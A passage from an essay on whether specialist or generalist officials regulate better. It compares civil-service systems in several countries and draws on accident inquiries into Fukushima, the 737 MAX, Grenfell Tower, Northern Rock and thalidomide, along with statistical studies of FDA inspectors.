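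The president fills about 4,000 posts above the career staff, more than 1,000 of them with the Senate's consent. This lets a new administration bring in a professor, an executive or a state official who knows a field and shares the president's aims. In Crawford and Sobel's model, shared aims make advice easier to trust.

The drawback of the American system is a lack of continuity. Appointees leave, their posts stand empty while the Senate considers replacements, and each new team has to learn how the agency works. Hugh Heclo's *A Government of Strangers* (1977) found that top appointees typically stayed for about two years. Fulton's British officials spent about as long in a post, but they moved to other jobs in government and took their experience of Whitehall with them. In the American system, the specialists below the appointees are the ones who remember how the agency's work has been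 done. They can keep the tests and inspections going, but they can't easily defend a long project against new leaders.

Congress tried to reduce both problems. In 1978 it created a Senior Executive Service, whose members were meant to move between agencies as managers, but most have stayed in the agencies where they made their careers. For nuclear power, it set up a commission of five members who serve staggered five-year terms, with no more than three from the same party. These terms protect commissioners only if the president respects them, and in June 2025 President Trump dismissed one commissioner, Christopher Hanson, years before his term was due to end.

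The nuclear commission's history also shows that hiring specialists for defined posts doesn't prevent conflicts of interest. The United States had no equivalent of the Corps des mines, but the commission's predecessor, the Atomic Energy Commission, both promoted and regulated nuclear power until Congress split the two jobs in 1974.

### India's case for specialists

India inherited its generalist administrative elite from British rule. Warren Hastings, the first governor-general of Bengal, wrote in a letter that an official should know enough of every science to understand those who could discuss it, and so be "what is contemptuously called a smatterer". *Debates on Administrative Reform in India* (Sharma, Unnikrishnan and Sharma, 2022) introduces its history of the debate over generalists with this letter. Generalism also suited the work, since one district officer might collect taxes, supervise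 the police and judge disputes. After independence, the Indian Administrative Service (IAS) kept both the generalist idea and the district posts.

India's first Administrative Reforms Commission criticised this inheritance in 1969. It argued that the colonial state had mainly enforced the law, kept order and raised revenue, whereas independent India was planning an economy and running programmes in fields its officials hardly knew. It said there was still "too great a reliance on the generalist" in the senior posts that shaped policy.

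The commission divided government posts into general administration, such as running a district; specialised administration, such as assessing income tax; and technical work, such as engineering. It wanted the relevant service to fill any post that needed a particular qualification or specialist experience, up to the most senior level. For the remaining policy posts at headquarters, officials from any service would compete to enter one of eight fields, including industry, agriculture and finance. They would compete after eight to twelve years' service and again after seventeen. An engineer could therefore reach a policy post, and an IAS officer could no longer expect one in any field that had a vacancy.

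This argument was more precise than Fulton's, though both were based on changes in government's tasks. The commission did not measure whether specialists got better results, and economists only tried to do so decades later.

In May 1969 the government told parliament it would carry out the commission's reports as far as feasible (Rajya Sabha, 1969). One lasting result was a system for reviewing how many posts each service needs, which *The Genesis*, by India's Ministry of Personnel, traces to the 1969 report. The reserved posts and the eight fields were less successful, and a second commission had to take up the same problem in 2008. It criticized earlier plans for confusing fields of work with ministries, but Sharma and colleagues point out that the twelve fields it proposed also looked a lot like ministries.

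By then reformers also meant something different by expertise. The first commission valued formal qualifications and special training, while the second wanted officials to gain broad knowledge of a sector by working in it for years. In 2015 a pay commission said that moving generalists between fields harmed policymaking. It reported that other services resented the IAS for having "arrogated to itself all power of governance", according to the Capacity Building Commission, which oversees officials' training. Vivek Rae, a member of the pay commission, disagreed, arguing that the IAS career, with its wide range of posts, was itself a specialisation, and that managerial skill mattered more than subject knowledge at the level where officials make policy.

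India still moves secretaries between unrelated fields. In July 2026 the government moved the mines secretary to the National Human Rights Commission and named the animal husbandry secretary to run higher education (Prokerala's *13 secretaries appointed as ACC clears major bureaucratic reshuffle* (2026)). In August it gave the higher education post to the corporate affairs secretary instead (Free Press Journal's *Centre Appoints Deepti Gaur Mukerjee As Higher Education Secretary* (2026)).

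Some of these moves involve technical oversight posts. In July, an IAS officer became a deputy director general in the directorate that regulates shipping (Deccan Chronicle's *Centre Appoints Telangana IAS Officer as Deputy DG in Shipping Ministry* (2026)). In September, another, who had overseen oil and gas exploration as director general of hydrocarbons, moved to the finance ministry's expenditure department (Prokerala's *ACC clears key additional secretary postings in fresh reshuffle* (2026)).

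Nuclear power is the one field where India put specialists in charge. Scientists and engineers have led its atomic energy department since the department was created. But for decades the nuclear safety regulator answered to a commission whose chairman also headed that department, which owned the power reactors. This was the same conflict of interest that had arisen in the United States.

### Recruiting outsiders in India

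In 2017 a government think tank and a group of senior officials proposed the more direct remedy of hiring experienced people from outside for middle and senior posts (Rajya Sabha (2024)). Indians call this lateral entry. The first advertisement, in 2018, drew 6,077 applications, and the government chose nine people to be joint secretaries, the rank that usually runs a policy division (The Quint's *Meet the Pvt Sector Experts to Join Govt via Lateral Entry Scheme*).

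On 17 August 2024 the recruiting commission advertised 45 more posts, ten for joint secretaries and 35 for directors or deputy secretaries (Business Standard's *Govt in talks on lateral entry requirements and future impact*). The government withdrew the notice within days. Critics objected that it made no provision for reservation, the rule that sets aside a share of government jobs for historically disadvantaged castes and tribes. In mid-2026 the minister for personnel, Jitendra Singh, said that the scheme had not been suspended but that nobody had found a workable way to apply reservation to it (*Lateral Entry Recruitment Not Suspended, But Reservation Model Still Elusive*, from Indian Masterminds, a news site about officials).

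Quotas are legally difficult to apply because the government treats each post as a separate vacancy, and a single job can't be divided. Singh has cited a Supreme Court judgment to support this (Indian Masterminds). The argument is easier to accept for one unusual post than for 45 in the same advertisement. The dispute that stopped the scheme was about who gets access to power and had little to do with whether outsiders did the work well.

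The last completed round was in 2023. The government has appointed 63 people, of whom 57 were in post in August 2024 and about two thirds in mid-2026. With no new rounds, their number will keep falling as contracts end. The scheme was always small compared with the ordinary system. ThePrint's *After an all-time low representation, 60% of new joint secretaries are from* reported that the government appointed 41 joint secretaries on a single day, 25 of them from the IAS, and that the IAS's share of these posts, once close to a monopoly, was at its lowest ever. Officers from other career services have probably reduced that share much more than the 63 outsiders, who were too few to make much difference.

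### Singapore's specialists in government

Singapore also inherited a British administrative service and has kept it small. Its officers move between ministries and agencies under central direction, and the most successful become permanent secretaries. Aaron Maniam, a former Singaporean official who now teaches at Oxford, defended these officers at the 2025 event where Finkelstein discussed the future of the generalist. Grama and Thomas report him saying that people sometimes mistook them for generalists when they were "specialists in the business of government".

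Vallance made much the same claim for British policy officials, and Vivek Rae's defence of the IAS is similar. The label does not add to an officer's knowledge of chemistry or software. Maniam also argued that moving officials around corrects their tendency to defend their own department's turf.

Singapore has kept its top officials in each post for longer, which in practice concedes part of the case against generalists. Maniam said that the people who deal with them "have actually loved this". He was speaking from experience and offered no measurements, but his praise is significant because he defends the system and the change made it less like the Whitehall that Fulton described. Japan also rotated its nuclear regulators, and investigators criticised the practice after the Fukushima accident.

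Many of Singapore's administrators have technical training but generalist careers. Lim Siong Guan and Peter Ho, who led the civil service one after the other from 1999 to 2010, both had engineering degrees. Someone who studied engineering and then worked in defence, education and finance doesn't fit neatly into either category in the British argument. Singapore also has no nuclear reactors, so it hasn't tested its generalists on nuclear power. Its greatest industrial hazards are refineries and chemical plants, whose operators have had to make a safety case to a specialist unit in the manpower ministry since 2017.

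### Why whole countries make poor experiments

These countries differ in much besides how they train officials, so better results in one can't simply be credited to its training. French state engineers work with a dominant, state-owned nuclear operator that runs many reactors of similar design. An inspector who learns one plant there knows a lot about the next, though a faulty batch of steel can also affect much of the fleet. American inspectors deal with many companies, most of them private and ready to go to court. Singapore bases its senior officials' pay on what high earners in the private sector make, and one party has governed since 1959, so its administrators have never had to serve a government that defeated the previous one.

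The four countries differ in at least four ways, so several explanations will fit any pattern of results. If Singapore's officials outperform India's, the cause could be longer postings, higher pay, a far smaller country or the absence of any change of government, and the comparison cannot separate these explanations.

Causation may also run the other way. A government that has decided to build dozens of reactors will recruit engineers and promote them, and later observers may conclude that it built the reactors because engineers held senior posts.

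Results are also hard to compare because the worst accidents are so rare. Suppose a fleet of 58 reactors runs for 30 years, or 1,740 reactor-years. If a poor regulator allows one severe accident in every 5,000 reactor-years, the fleet still has a 71 percent chance of avoiding one. A regulator twice as good, with one accident in every 10,000, raises the chance to 84 percent. Thirty years without a severe accident are therefore only slightly more likely under the better regulator, and provide almost no evidence about how inspectors' education affects safety.

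Changes within one country are easier to interpret. India's outside recruits worked under the same ministers and laws as career officials in similar posts, so comparing the two groups' work would hold much else constant. However, the government chose which posts to open, and presumably picked those where it expected outsiders to do well.

Foreign examples are more useful for refuting claims that something can't be done than for showing what works best. Defenders of the old Administrative Class sometimes implied that technical people could not learn to run a ministry, but French engineers have run parts of ministries for generations. The French record doesn't show whether they ran them better than a British classicist would have.

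## What accident investigations say about regulators' skills

Accident investigators read a regulator's emails, question its staff and work out who knew what on a given day, so they can learn things that comparisons between countries can't show. Investigators of four failures, in nuclear power, aviation, building safety and banking, found that a lack of expertise did real harm. But in all four cases somebody already knew enough to be worried, though the authority to act lay with someone else.

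### Fukushima's rotating regulators

On 11 March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami knocked out power to the reactor cooling systems at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan, and three reactors melted down. Four separate bodies investigated. *Lessons From Fukushima*, a scholarly comparison of their reports, reports that each body's founders expected the others to be biased. Even so, the investigators mostly found the same basic problems, including weak oversight.

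At the time of the Fukushima accident, Japan's nuclear regulator was the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA), which belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power. The government's Investigation Committee on the Accident at Fukushima Nuclear Power Stations interviewed 772 people for its *Final Report* (2012), which describes NISA's staffing in the chapter *Items to be Considered in Terms of Prevention of Accidents and Expansion of Damage*. NISA hired some technical experts in mid-career, mostly engineers from reactor manufacturers and people from the armed forces who knew about disaster prevention. Its other officials, including engineers, belonged to the ministry as a whole and normally changed posts every two or three years. The committee concluded that these frequent moves made it hard to develop specialised technical ability.

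Japan rotated staff for reasons set out in a 2009 cabinet policy, which instructed departments to give staff varied experience and to avoid the harm that can follow when one person holds a post for too long. But staff moved at the same interval that Fulton's committee had complained about in Britain in 1968, and this applied to engineers as well as administrators. Hiring engineers does little for a regulator if they leave as soon as they understand the plants.

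NISA's leaders also had too many other duties. They oversaw industrial safety as well as nuclear power, so an accident with a gas water heater could take up the director-general's time. Within nuclear power, they dealt with a series of crises, including falsified inspection records in 2002, a burst pipe in 2004 and an earthquake in 2007. A group studying how to use risk estimates in regulation suspended its work from November 2006 to September 2010 because another scandal over falsified records took priority (same committee chapter).

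Long service did not guarantee good work either. The Nuclear Safety Commission, a separate body that wrote the guides NISA applied, relied on committees of outside experts who had no fixed terms and no deadlines. They took more than five years to revise the guide on earthquakes. In 1979 they began revising the guide on where to build reactors, but they eventually gave up. NISA, whose officials left too soon to become experts, waited for these guides instead of writing its own.

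In 2002, for example, the Japanese government's earthquake research headquarters warned that a large tsunami earthquake could happen anywhere along the Japan Trench, including off Fukushima, where none had been recorded. The government committee interviewed seismologists and found that they had been divided over this warning. The disaster-planning council left such an earthquake out of its work. TEPCO, the plant's owner, estimated the yearly chance of a tsunami higher than the plant was designed for at roughly one in 10,000 and concluded that the risk was not high.

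In 2008 TEPCO's engineers tried applying the 2002 warning to their own plant and calculated a wave of up to 15.7 metres. The reactors stood on ground 10 metres above the sea. The company asked for more research and did not give NISA the figure until 7 March 2011, four days before the disaster. NISA had already told operators to recheck their plants against earthquakes, but it let them leave tsunamis for their final reports, and TEPCO had not submitted Fukushima's when the tsunami struck.

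The knowledge therefore existed among TEPCO's engineers and some government seismologists, and NISA's ministry had the authority to act on it. NISA should have connected them, but nobody there had both the time and the standing to ask for TEPCO's calculation. NISA failed to notice the problem partly because it had too few specialists and partly because of how it used the ones it had.

Japan's parliament, the National Diet, appointed its own commission to investigate the Fukushima accident. Its chairman, Kiyoshi Kurokawa, was a doctor, and its members included a seismologist, a chemist, a former ambassador, lawyers and a science journalist. The US National Research Council's *Lessons Learned from the Fukushima Nuclear Accident for Improving Safety* (2014) quotes the commission as saying that the "lack of expertise" at NISA, the nuclear regulator, had led to regulatory capture, and that the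 regulators let operators apply rules voluntarily. The report also cites Wang and Chen, who found that NISA had too few full-time technical experts to write comprehensive rules and depended largely on current or retired engineers from the industry. Senior officials took jobs with the companies when they retired, and company experts moved into government posts.

But the commission blamed organisation and collusion more than any individual's incompetence. It said the regulators and the companies both wanted to avoid shutdowns and lawsuits, so they repeatedly put off rules that might cause them. Kurokawa wrote in *The official report of The Fukushima Nuclear Accident Independent Investigation Commission* that if other Japanese people had held the same posts, "the result may well have been the same". If he was right, a better engineer in the same job would probably have given way to the same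 pressure.

Kurokawa's explanation for that pressure is less convincing. He called the accident a disaster "Made in Japan" and traced it to obedience, insularity and other habits of Japanese culture. But investigators have also found officials deferring to industry and keeping bad news from their superiors in countries with very different cultures. The government's committee was also milder about collusion. It thought the Nuclear Safety Commission's checks gave NISA independence in practice, which is hard to reconcile with the parliamentary commission's account of both bodies.

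### Japan's new nuclear regulator

Parliament replaced NISA with the Nuclear Regulation Authority. Under the *Nuclear Regulation Authority Establishment Act* of June 2012, the prime minister appoints a chair and four members with expertise in nuclear safety, with the consent of both houses. The Act also barred staff of every rank from transferring to a body that promoted nuclear power. For the first five years, it allowed exceptions where a transfer was unavoidable given the person's motivation and aptitude. In *METI ties to continue at new nuclear regulatory agency*, a report for the newspaper Asahi Shimbun, Sekine wrote that the rule would at first bind only seven senior officials out of a staff of 485.

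The exception was made because many of the new regulator's staff had come from the old one and expected a career across the ministry. An official who can never return to the ministry has more reason to learn nuclear safety and less reason to please a future boss there. But a ban on returning also makes the job less attractive to ambitious officials, so the state has to offer a decent career inside the regulator. The Investigation Committee had recommended this, asking for lifetime careers, better conditions and longer practical training. It also wanted the regulator to develop people who could manage an organisation.

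In March 2014 the authority absorbed 384 people from the separate body that had given NISA technical support, which brought its staff to around 1,000, according to The Japan Times' *NRA adds 384 staff from defunct agency* (2014). NISA had sometimes sent people from this support body to international meetings because its own officials were too busy.

In January 2016, the International Atomic Energy Agency sent nineteen senior regulators from seventeen countries, with five of its own staff, to review Japan's new nuclear authority. The *Report of the Integrated Regulatory Review Service (IRRS) Mission to Japan* (2016) praised the authority as independent and transparent. More than 80 percent of its staff had technical backgrounds. Yet the authority had concluded that it did not have enough qualified people, and the reviewers doubted that it could recruit and keep them.

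Many of the other weaknesses were in management. Departments worked in isolation, with separate divisions and procedures for two types of reactor. Managers could not say how many hours their staff spent inspecting reactors, or whether that effort matched the risks. When the authority listed the skills its staff needed, it left out knowledge of how people and organisations contribute to accidents. The law also limited what inspectors could do. A regulator staffed by engineers can have all of these problems, and a good administrator might fix several of them sooner than another engineer would.

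The reviewers also recommended moving staff between jobs inside the authority. Someone who moves from licensing reactors to inspecting them can still use what they learned, whereas the old practice moved people from reactors to fields such as trade policy, where little of that knowledge applies.

The Jakarta Post's *Japan to raise nuke safety check competency per IAEA review* (2016) reported that Japan's nuclear regulator would revise the law, nearly double its inspection staff and send some inspectors to the United States for training. A second IAEA team came four years later to check progress on thirteen recommendations and thirteen suggestions, according to JAIF, a Japanese nuclear industry association. Nuclear Engineering International, a trade magazine, reported that Japan had carried out many of them and now had an inspection programme with greater powers.

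Critics still disagree about whether the authority is too far from the industry or too close to it. Suzuki, in *10-year Investigation Commission on the Fukushima Nuclear Accident*, argued that its independence had turned into isolation. He compared its rules to homework, because the regulator sets detailed tasks, the company completes them, and everyone assumes the plant is safe, even though the regulator may have overlooked something. The authority's first chairman, Shunichi Tanaka, defended holding all discussions in public because people would distrust private ones. Suzuki replied that companies were unlikely to ask for a rule change in front of an audience that already distrusted them.

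In January 2026 CNIC, a group critical of nuclear power, made nearly the opposite complaint in *The Nuclear Regulation Authority should implement strict regulations to ensure its independence*. It found that the number of people on loan to the authority from private companies had risen significantly since 2012. Some came from companies the authority regulates and worked in its licensing departments. They are not allowed to handle their own employer's business, and they are a small share of a staff of 1,064. Like Britain's nuclear inspectorate, the authority needs people who understand reactors, and most such people work for the industry.

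### The Boeing 737 MAX and the delegated engineers

Two new Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, one in Indonesia in October 2018 and the other in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the plane's nose down because a single faulty sensor indicated that the nose was too high. The pilots could not regain control. Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manual with the agreement of the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA).

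The FAA has never had enough engineers to check every part of every aircraft, so it authorises company employees to do some of the checking on its behalf. Until 2009, it chose these people itself and they reported to its engineers. Under the newer arrangement, Boeing chose and managed them in a unit of about 1,500 employees. An FAA office of about 45 people oversaw the unit.

Delegating checks to the company is a sensible response to a shortage of government expertise. The person who knows most about a new flight-control system probably helped to build it, and a government engineer would take years to repeat all the work. Delegation works if the company's checkers report problems and the regulator knows enough to decide which questions to handle itself.

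After the second crash, the FAA asked specialists from its own staff, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities to examine what had gone wrong. Their report, the *Joint Authorities Technical Review* (2019), found that the FAA had too few specialists on the project and that some had little experience. The FAA knew something about MCAS, but Boeing had described it in pieces to different groups. Boeing also made MCAS more powerful during flight testing, and some of the FAA officials who needed to know this did not find out.

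MCAS moved the horizontal part of the tail in a way that was new to aircraft design. The reviewers thought that if the FAA's technical staff had understood this, they would probably have demanded a special analysis, which would probably have revealed that MCAS could overpower the pilot's controls. This is unusually specific evidence that expertise inside a regulator could have prevented an accident, but it is a judgement about something that did not happen, made by reviewers who already knew which system to examine.

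They also reported signs that Boeing put undue pressure on the employees who checked its work for the FAA. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure investigated this further in *The Design, Development and Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). In 2012, a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds to respond when the system activated wrongly, and described the result as catastrophic. Several of the authorised employees knew about the test, but the committee found no sign that any of them told the FAA.

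The committee also found FAA managers overruling their own engineers. The 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier models, and FAA specialists worried that fragments from a broken engine could cut the cable that controls the rudder. Boeing objected to the cost and delay of a redesign, and FAA managers accepted its position. Although the rudder cable had nothing to do with either crash, the case shows that specialists can notice a hazard, analyze it and tell their managers without changing the decision.

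The 737 MAX involved two separate failures. The engineers who might have challenged the MCAS software did not know enough about it, and managers did not back the engineers who challenged the rudder cable design. Hiring more engineers would have helped with the first problem but not necessarily the second.

The managers were not all generalists. Ali Bahrami, who headed aviation safety at the FAA when both aircraft crashed, was an aeronautical engineer. He had worked for an aircraft manufacturer, then the FAA, then the industry's trade association, and then the FAA again. Like the French mines engineers who move between EDF and the regulator, he brought both technical knowledge and a risk of capture. The committee's Democratic majority wrote the report and Republicans did not endorse it, so its judgements about motives deserve more caution than the emails and test results it published.

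In December 2018, after the first crash, FAA analysts estimated that without a fix the aircraft might suffer about fifteen more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. The FAA let it keep flying while Boeing worked on new software, assuming that a warning to pilots would be enough in the meantime. The agency had a specialist's estimate of the danger and full legal power to ground the aircraft, but it misjudged how much time it had.

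In December 2020 Congress gave the FAA a say in which Boeing employees do the delegated work and barred company managers from interfering with them. Congress did not end delegation, because the FAA would have had to find hundreds of engineers to replace those employees.

### Grenfell Tower and the lone specialist

On 14 June 2017 a fire that started in a kitchen spread up the outside of Grenfell Tower, a block of flats in west London, and killed 72 people. The tower's new cladding had thin aluminium sheets around a core of polyethylene, a plastic that burns fiercely. The government's housing department was responsible for the building regulations and the official guidance for builders on how to comply with them.

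The public inquiry into the Grenfell Tower fire published its final report in September 2024. Sir Martin Moore-Bick, the retired judge who led it, and his two colleagues, an architect and a former head of a housing association, described decades of failure by government and industry. In 2001 the department responsible for building guidance had paid for a large-scale test of the kind of cladding later used on Grenfell, and flames climbed the whole rig within minutes. The department did not publish the result or tighten the guidance. In 2013, after six people had died in a fire at another London block, a coroner asked the department to make the guidance clearer. It was still working on a review when Grenfell burned.

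By then the department had information about the danger in its files, and one of its officials, Brian Martin, understood it. Martin managed the fire safety guidance day to day. He was a specialist who had worked in building control and for the Building Research Establishment, a former government laboratory, before joining the department permanently. At a meeting in 2014, people from the cladding industry warned him that builders were misreading the guidance and using dangerous panels. He agreed to publish a clarification, but it never appeared.

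The inquiry's panel found that Martin had not told more senior officials about serious risks he knew of. It also blamed those officials for leaving such an important subject to one fairly junior person and not supervising him properly. Martin told the inquiry that he had become a "single point of failure". That description seems fair, because a department with only one expert on a subject has nobody else who can notice when the expert is wrong, overworked or slow to act.

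Fulton described administrators who kept specialists away from decisions. Martin, by contrast, had a great deal of freedom, mainly because nobody above him knew enough to ask what he was doing with it. A generalist manager didn't need to understand how polyethylene burns, only to keep asking what had happened to the coroner's recommendation until there was an answer.

Ministers made it harder to raise such problems. Governments after 2010 wanted fewer rules for business, and at one stage a department that added a regulatory cost had to remove costs worth twice as much. The panel concluded that this policy so dominated the department's thinking that officials delayed or ignored even matters of life and death. Lord Pickles, the minister in charge until 2015, told the inquiry that the policy had not covered building safety regulations. The panel rejected this because his officials' evidence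 and documents from the time contradicted him.

The department's outside experts were not a reliable substitute for in-house expertise. The government had sold the Building Research Establishment in 1997, and the laboratory came to depend partly on testing products for their manufacturers. The panel criticised its work on external walls for poor practice and a lack of scientific rigour, and found that the laboratory had sometimes tried to accommodate customers. The department had also restricted what it asked the laboratory to investigate, and it lacked the expertise to specify and judge the technical advice it was buying.

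Moore-Bick's panel made 58 recommendations. It wanted a single regulator for construction, and a chief construction adviser with enough money and staff to advise ministers on the whole industry. It also wanted the law to protect the title of fire engineer, so that nobody could practise without proven competence. Its least technical recommendation, which may be among the most useful, was that the government should keep a public record of what inquiries, coroners and parliamentary committees have recommended and what it has done about each recommendation.

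In February 2025 the government accepted all the recommendations, nine of them only in principle. Later that year it appointed Thouria Istephan, the architect on the inquiry's panel, as interim chief construction adviser. In January 2026 the Building Safety Regulator, which Parliament created after the fire, moved out of the Health and Safety Executive into a new body that is meant to become the single regulator. The Building Safety Regulator had already run short of specialists, which can slow approvals and leave people in dangerous buildings for longer. In December 2025 a House of Lords committee complained that its slow approvals were holding up new homes and delaying repairs to unsafe ones.

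### Northern Rock's missing supervisors

Northern Rock was a mortgage bank in Newcastle that had grown very quickly. It raised about three quarters of its money from financial markets and the rest from savers. When those markets froze in August 2007, it could not replace loans that were falling due, and in September customers queued to take their money out. The government nationalised it in February 2008.

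In *The Supervision of Northern Rock* (2008), internal auditors at the Financial Services Authority (FSA), which supervised British banks, reported four failings. FSA supervisors had not pressed Northern Rock's managers about the weaknesses of the bank's business model. The supervisors' own managers had not checked their work. Too few people were supervising the bank, and the FSA had not made sure that they used all its information about risks.

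Three heads of department were responsible for Northern Rock between January 2005 and August 2007, and turnover was high among the people who supervised it directly. In that time the supervisors held eight regular meetings with the bank, five of them on a single day. Their 2006 assessment contained little analysis of its finances and no proper comparison with similar banks. They decided that the bank didn't need a programme to reduce its risks, and that the next full assessment could wait three years.

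The FSA had the legal power to demand more capital or limit the bank's growth. It also employed people who studied the mortgage and funding markets, and in April 2007 the Bank of England had publicly warned that banks were relying more heavily on those markets. But the supervisors who needed this knowledge did not have it, even though their colleagues did. Each new supervisor had to learn about the bank from a file that contained little information.

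Turnover probably mattered more than training here. An accountant who takes over the supervision of a bank for a few months may understand its balance sheet but miss a change in its funding, because they don't know how it was funded before. Yet supervisors who stayed for ten years might have come to admire a bank that many investors then considered a success. The auditors were right to criticise the managers as well, because somebody outside the team should have asked why it held so few meetings and did so little analysis.

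Unlike most accident investigators, these auditors compared the supervision of Northern Rock with that of other large firms. They found it at the extreme end of the range, which makes it harder to dismiss the case as ordinary supervision that happened to coincide with a crisis. Their admissions are credible because they were reporting on their own employer. For the same reason, their conclusion that the FSA's general approach was sound but badly applied is less reliable. A year later the FSA's new chairman, Adair Turner, decided that the approach itself had relied too much on markets to correct themselves.

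The FSA responded by putting more supervisors on each large bank, hiring more specialists and requiring managers to review their work more often.

### Frances Kelsey's refusal

In September 1960 the American company Richardson-Merrell asked the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to approve thalidomide, a sedative that was already on sale in West Germany and Britain. The application looked easy enough for a newcomer, and the FDA gave it to Frances Kelsey, who had joined the month before.

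Kelsey had a medical degree and a doctorate in pharmacology. As a student she had helped to investigate a medicine whose poisonous solvent killed more than a hundred Americans in 1937. During the war she had studied how drugs affected pregnant rabbits and found that the foetus could not break down a drug that the mother could. She and two colleagues, a chemist and a pharmacologist, thought the evidence for thalidomide was poor. In early 1961 she read a letter in the *British Medical Journal* from a doctor whose patients had developed nerve damage after taking the drug. The company had not told her about the nerve damage, and she asked for proof that thalidomide would not harm a foetus.

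The law let Kelsey act on her doubts. Congress had passed the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act in 1938, after the poisonings that she had studied. A company could not sell a new drug until it had applied to the FDA, and the application took effect automatically after sixty days unless the agency objected. Kelsey could delay thalidomide without proving that it was dangerous, because whenever she found the application incomplete, the company had to submit more evidence and the sixty days began again. She kept finding it incomplete for more than a year.

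Frances Kelsey reviewed the application to sell thalidomide in the United States for the Food and Drug Administration. The company contacted her and her superiors about fifty times and complained that she was unreasonable, but her superiors supported her. In November 1961 a German doctor linked the drug to severe birth defects, and the company withdrew its application the following March. Thalidomide harmed more than 10,000 babies around the world.

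Britain had good pharmacologists too, but new medicines could go on sale there without approval from any public body. A British scientist with Kelsey's doubts could have written to a journal, as one doctor did, but could not have kept the drug off the market. The government set up a committee to examine new drugs only after the disaster.

Even in the United States, a company could give an unapproved drug to doctors for trials without the FDA's permission. Richardson-Merrell had sent more than two million thalidomide tablets to over a thousand doctors this way. The FDA later counted seventeen children in the United States harmed by the drug, some of whose mothers had taken these tablets. In October 1962 Congress gave the agency control over trials and ended automatic approval.

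Frances Kelsey usually gets the credit for keeping thalidomide off the US market, and she deserves it. But the political scientist Daniel Carpenter argued in *Reputation and Power* (2010) that the FDA's medical officers had been developing habits of tough scientific review for years before she arrived. This makes the case more useful as evidence, because a state can't plan to hire someone like her, but it can give a small team of specialists the right to demand more evidence and managers who will take the angry phone calls.

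### Hindsight and the cases nobody investigates

In 1975, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff measured the effect of hindsight by giving people a description of an obscure nineteenth-century war and asking them how likely various outcomes had been. Those he had told the result rated that outcome as more likely than others did, even when he asked them to ignore what they knew. Accident investigators face the same difficulty, with much stronger feelings involved.

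Kurokawa wrote that people could and should have foreseen the Fukushima accident. In a ruling that Suzuki discusses, a Tokyo court later acquitted three former TEPCO executives because it did not accept that they could have predicted such a tsunami. In 2022, Japan's Supreme Court ruled that the state did not have to compensate evacuees. It reasoned that a sea wall built for the forecast tsunami would probably not have prevented the accident, because the real one was much larger. Courts require more proof than inquiries do, and one judge dissented. Still, a better-staffed regulator might have demanded the forecast, believed it and ordered a wall without preventing the accident.

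Accident reports, like the historians' cases, are a selected sample, so they can't show how often regulators with the same staffing avoided disaster. Suppose 80 out of 100 regulators rotate their staff every two years and 20 do not, and one in twenty of each group has a disaster. Investigators will examine five disasters and find rapid rotation in four of them. Rotation will look like a cause, although it made no difference to the disaster rate.

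The Onagawa plant, farther up the same coast, was closer to the earthquake than Fukushima Daiichi. A wave of about 13 metres reached it, but its owner had built it almost 15 metres above the sea, and it shut down safely. NISA oversaw both plants with the same rotating staff, so its weaknesses can't explain why only one of them flooded. They do help explain why so much depended on each company's judgement.

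Regulators' successes are even harder to find. People know that Kelsey was right to refuse thalidomide because the drug harmed children in countries that sold it. If every country had refused it, the application would be forgotten. Nobody holds an inquiry when a reactor does not melt down, and investigators do not usually count the useful drugs or safe designs that a cautious official delayed.

Accident reports are therefore weak evidence about how often a kind of staffing fails, but good evidence about how a failure happened. An email in which a manager overrules an engineer's objection does not depend on hindsight, because it dates from before the accident. The Grenfell panel could trace the coroner's recommendation through the department, and the FSA's auditors could count meetings. The same few mechanisms also appear in different countries and industries, so they are less likely to be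 peculiar to one institution. Too few people knew the subject, they did not stay long enough or have time to think, and those who noticed a problem could not make anyone act on it.

| Case | Who had the knowledge | Who had the authority | What happened between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fukushima, 2011 | TEPCO's engineers and some seismologists | NISA and its ministry | Rotating, overstretched officials did not press for the company's estimate and left tsunamis until later |
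| Boeing 737 MAX, 2018–19 | Boeing staff, and FAA engineers on some issues | FAA managers | Boeing's checkers did not pass on a test result, and managers overruled engineers on another hazard |
| Grenfell Tower, 2017 | One specialist official, and people in the cladding industry | Housing ministers | The official did not report the danger upwards, and nobody above him asked |
| Northern Rock, 2007 | Market analysts at the FSA and the Bank of England | The FSA | Supervisors changed too often and did too little analysis to apply the warnings to the bank |
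| Thalidomide, 1960–62 | Kelsey and her colleagues | The FDA | The specialists could demand more evidence before any sale, and their managers supported them |

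## Statistical studies of officials' expertise and results

Economists and political scientists collect records of thousands of inspections or government programmes and estimate how the results vary with the training, experience and careers of the officials responsible. Unlike accident investigations, these studies try to include cases where nothing went wrong. Of the officials studied, inspectors are the closest match to the people who test AI models, because both have to judge a firm's product with limited time and access.

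### Inspectors of drug factories

FDA investigators inspect factories that make medicines for the American market. The agency's manufacturing rules are broad, so investigators have a lot of discretion. They may find nothing wrong, ask the company to fix something voluntarily, or recommend official action, such as a warning letter or a seizure.

Macher, Mayo and Nickerson (2011) concluded in *Regulator Heterogeneity and Endogenous Efforts to Close the Information Asymmetry Gap* that an inspection's result depended partly on which investigator carried it out, and that training and experience explained some of the difference. An earlier draft, *Exploring the Information Asymmetry Gap*, gives detailed figures for 14,162 inspections of 3,753 factories by 783 investigators between 1990 and 2003. After they allowed for each factory's products, its previous result and the reason for the visit, the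 toughest investigator was still 44 percentage points more likely than the average one to call for official action. The economist Jonathan Feinstein had earlier found large differences between inspectors of American nuclear plants.

Recent practice seemed to matter a great deal. An investigator who had carried out ten inspections in the past year was 20 percentage points more likely to call for official action than one who had carried out five. Inspections from the year before that generally made no clear difference, and Macher and colleagues took this as a sign that investigators forget. If so, an official who returns to a field after two years elsewhere may have lost much of their skill.

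FDA investigators who had taken a course on sterilisation were about 26 percentage points more likely to call for official action, while those who had taken one on making active ingredients were about 33 points less likely. The second group may have been better able to recognise when an odd-looking process was harmless, but the FDA may also have sent them to better-run factories. Nobody checked independently which factories were unsafe, so the study can't show whether trained investigators reached better conclusions.

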